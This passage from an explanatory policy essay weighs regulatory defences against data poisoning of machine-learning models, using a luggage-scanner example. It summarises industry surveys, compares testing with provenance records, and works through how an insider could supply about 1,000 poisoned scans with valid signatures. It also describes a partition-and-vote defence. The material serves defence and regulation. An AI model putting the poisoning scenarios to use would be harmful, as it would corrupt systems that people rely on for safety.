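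Testing on independent data is good practice and would expose many ordinary faults. It would not reveal a targeted attack on one patient's scan, for the same reason it doesn't reveal the attack on one bag.

### What companies say they do

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 organisations, which ranked poisoning as their top concern. Of these, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The interviewers suspected that some of the concern about poisoning came from publicity around Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Those users acted openly, so the ranking is poor evidence that companies feared clean-label attacks in particular.

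In a larger survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) questioned 271 practitioners to compare what researchers assume about attackers with how companies use AI. They found that all six attack types they studied, including poisoning, could apply to systems in use, and that researchers often assume the attacker has information that outsiders seldom have. This agrees with the retests described earlier and supports putting realistic limits on the attacker in any required test. Neither survey shows how many companies test for poisoning before deploying a model.

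### Testing the model or controlling the data

Regulators could require a test of the system, proof of where the data came from, or both. The case for testing is that it measures whether the scanner can be made to pass a dangerous bag, which is what people care about and what good paperwork can't rule out. The advantage of controlling the data is that no one has to guess the attack, as a tester must, because a hash reveals any change to a file.

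"Testing" can also mean two different things, and only one of them concerns poison. For the luggage scanner, the methods would catch different problems:

| What happens | Altered inputs tried on the finished scanner | Trial poisoning of a copy of the training data | Provenance records, hashes and signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smuggler packs an object designed to fool the scanner | May catch it | No help | No help |
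| An intruder alters approved scans on the maker's server | Very unlikely to catch it | Shows how much damage is possible | Catch it |
| A supplier alters scans before signing them | Very unlikely to catch it | Shows how much damage is possible | Miss it, but help to trace it later |
| The maker adapts a public network that someone has already poisoned | Unlikely to catch it | Unlikely to catch it | Show only that the file is the published one |

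The third row shows the main weakness of relying on records. Suppose 200 airports each supply 5,000 of the million scans. The attack in the luggage example needed about 1,000 altered scans, so one dishonest employee could supply them all, with valid signatures. To prevent this by limiting each supplier's share, the maker would need more than 1,000 suppliers.

Records make other protections more practical. If the maker trusts the signatures, it can divide the scans by airport for the voting method described in the previous section. Suppose it trained one model on each of 20 groups of ten airports. A corrupt airport could then change only one vote, however many scans it altered, and if all 20 models agreed that a bag was unsafe, nine corrupt airports could not reverse the answer. Each model would train on 50,000 scans, far more than in the laboratory versions. Records also make repairs easier,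 because once investigators suspect an airport, the maker can drop its 5,000 scans, half a percent of the total, and retrain.

If a law required only "a poisoning test", providers would have a reason to choose the easiest one. Published success rates for gradient matching varied widely with the test conditions, so a provider could pick the mildest conditions and still comply. To be worth much, the rule would have to specify the attacks, the perturbation bound, the poison budget, what the attacker knows and the number of targets. It should also include clean-label attacks by name.

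A duty to control the data is easier to write and inspect than a duty to run trial poisoning, and for a scanner maker it should come first. The maker gets its scans from a limited number of machines, so it can have each one sign its files. Trial poisoning is most useful for the risk that signatures leave open, and a regulator could require it whenever scans come from suppliers the maker doesn't control. Developers who train on billions of web pages can't get signatures from most of their sources, and strict hash checks can force them to discard much of the data, as with CC-3M. They can record addresses and dates but would have to rely much more on filtering and testing.
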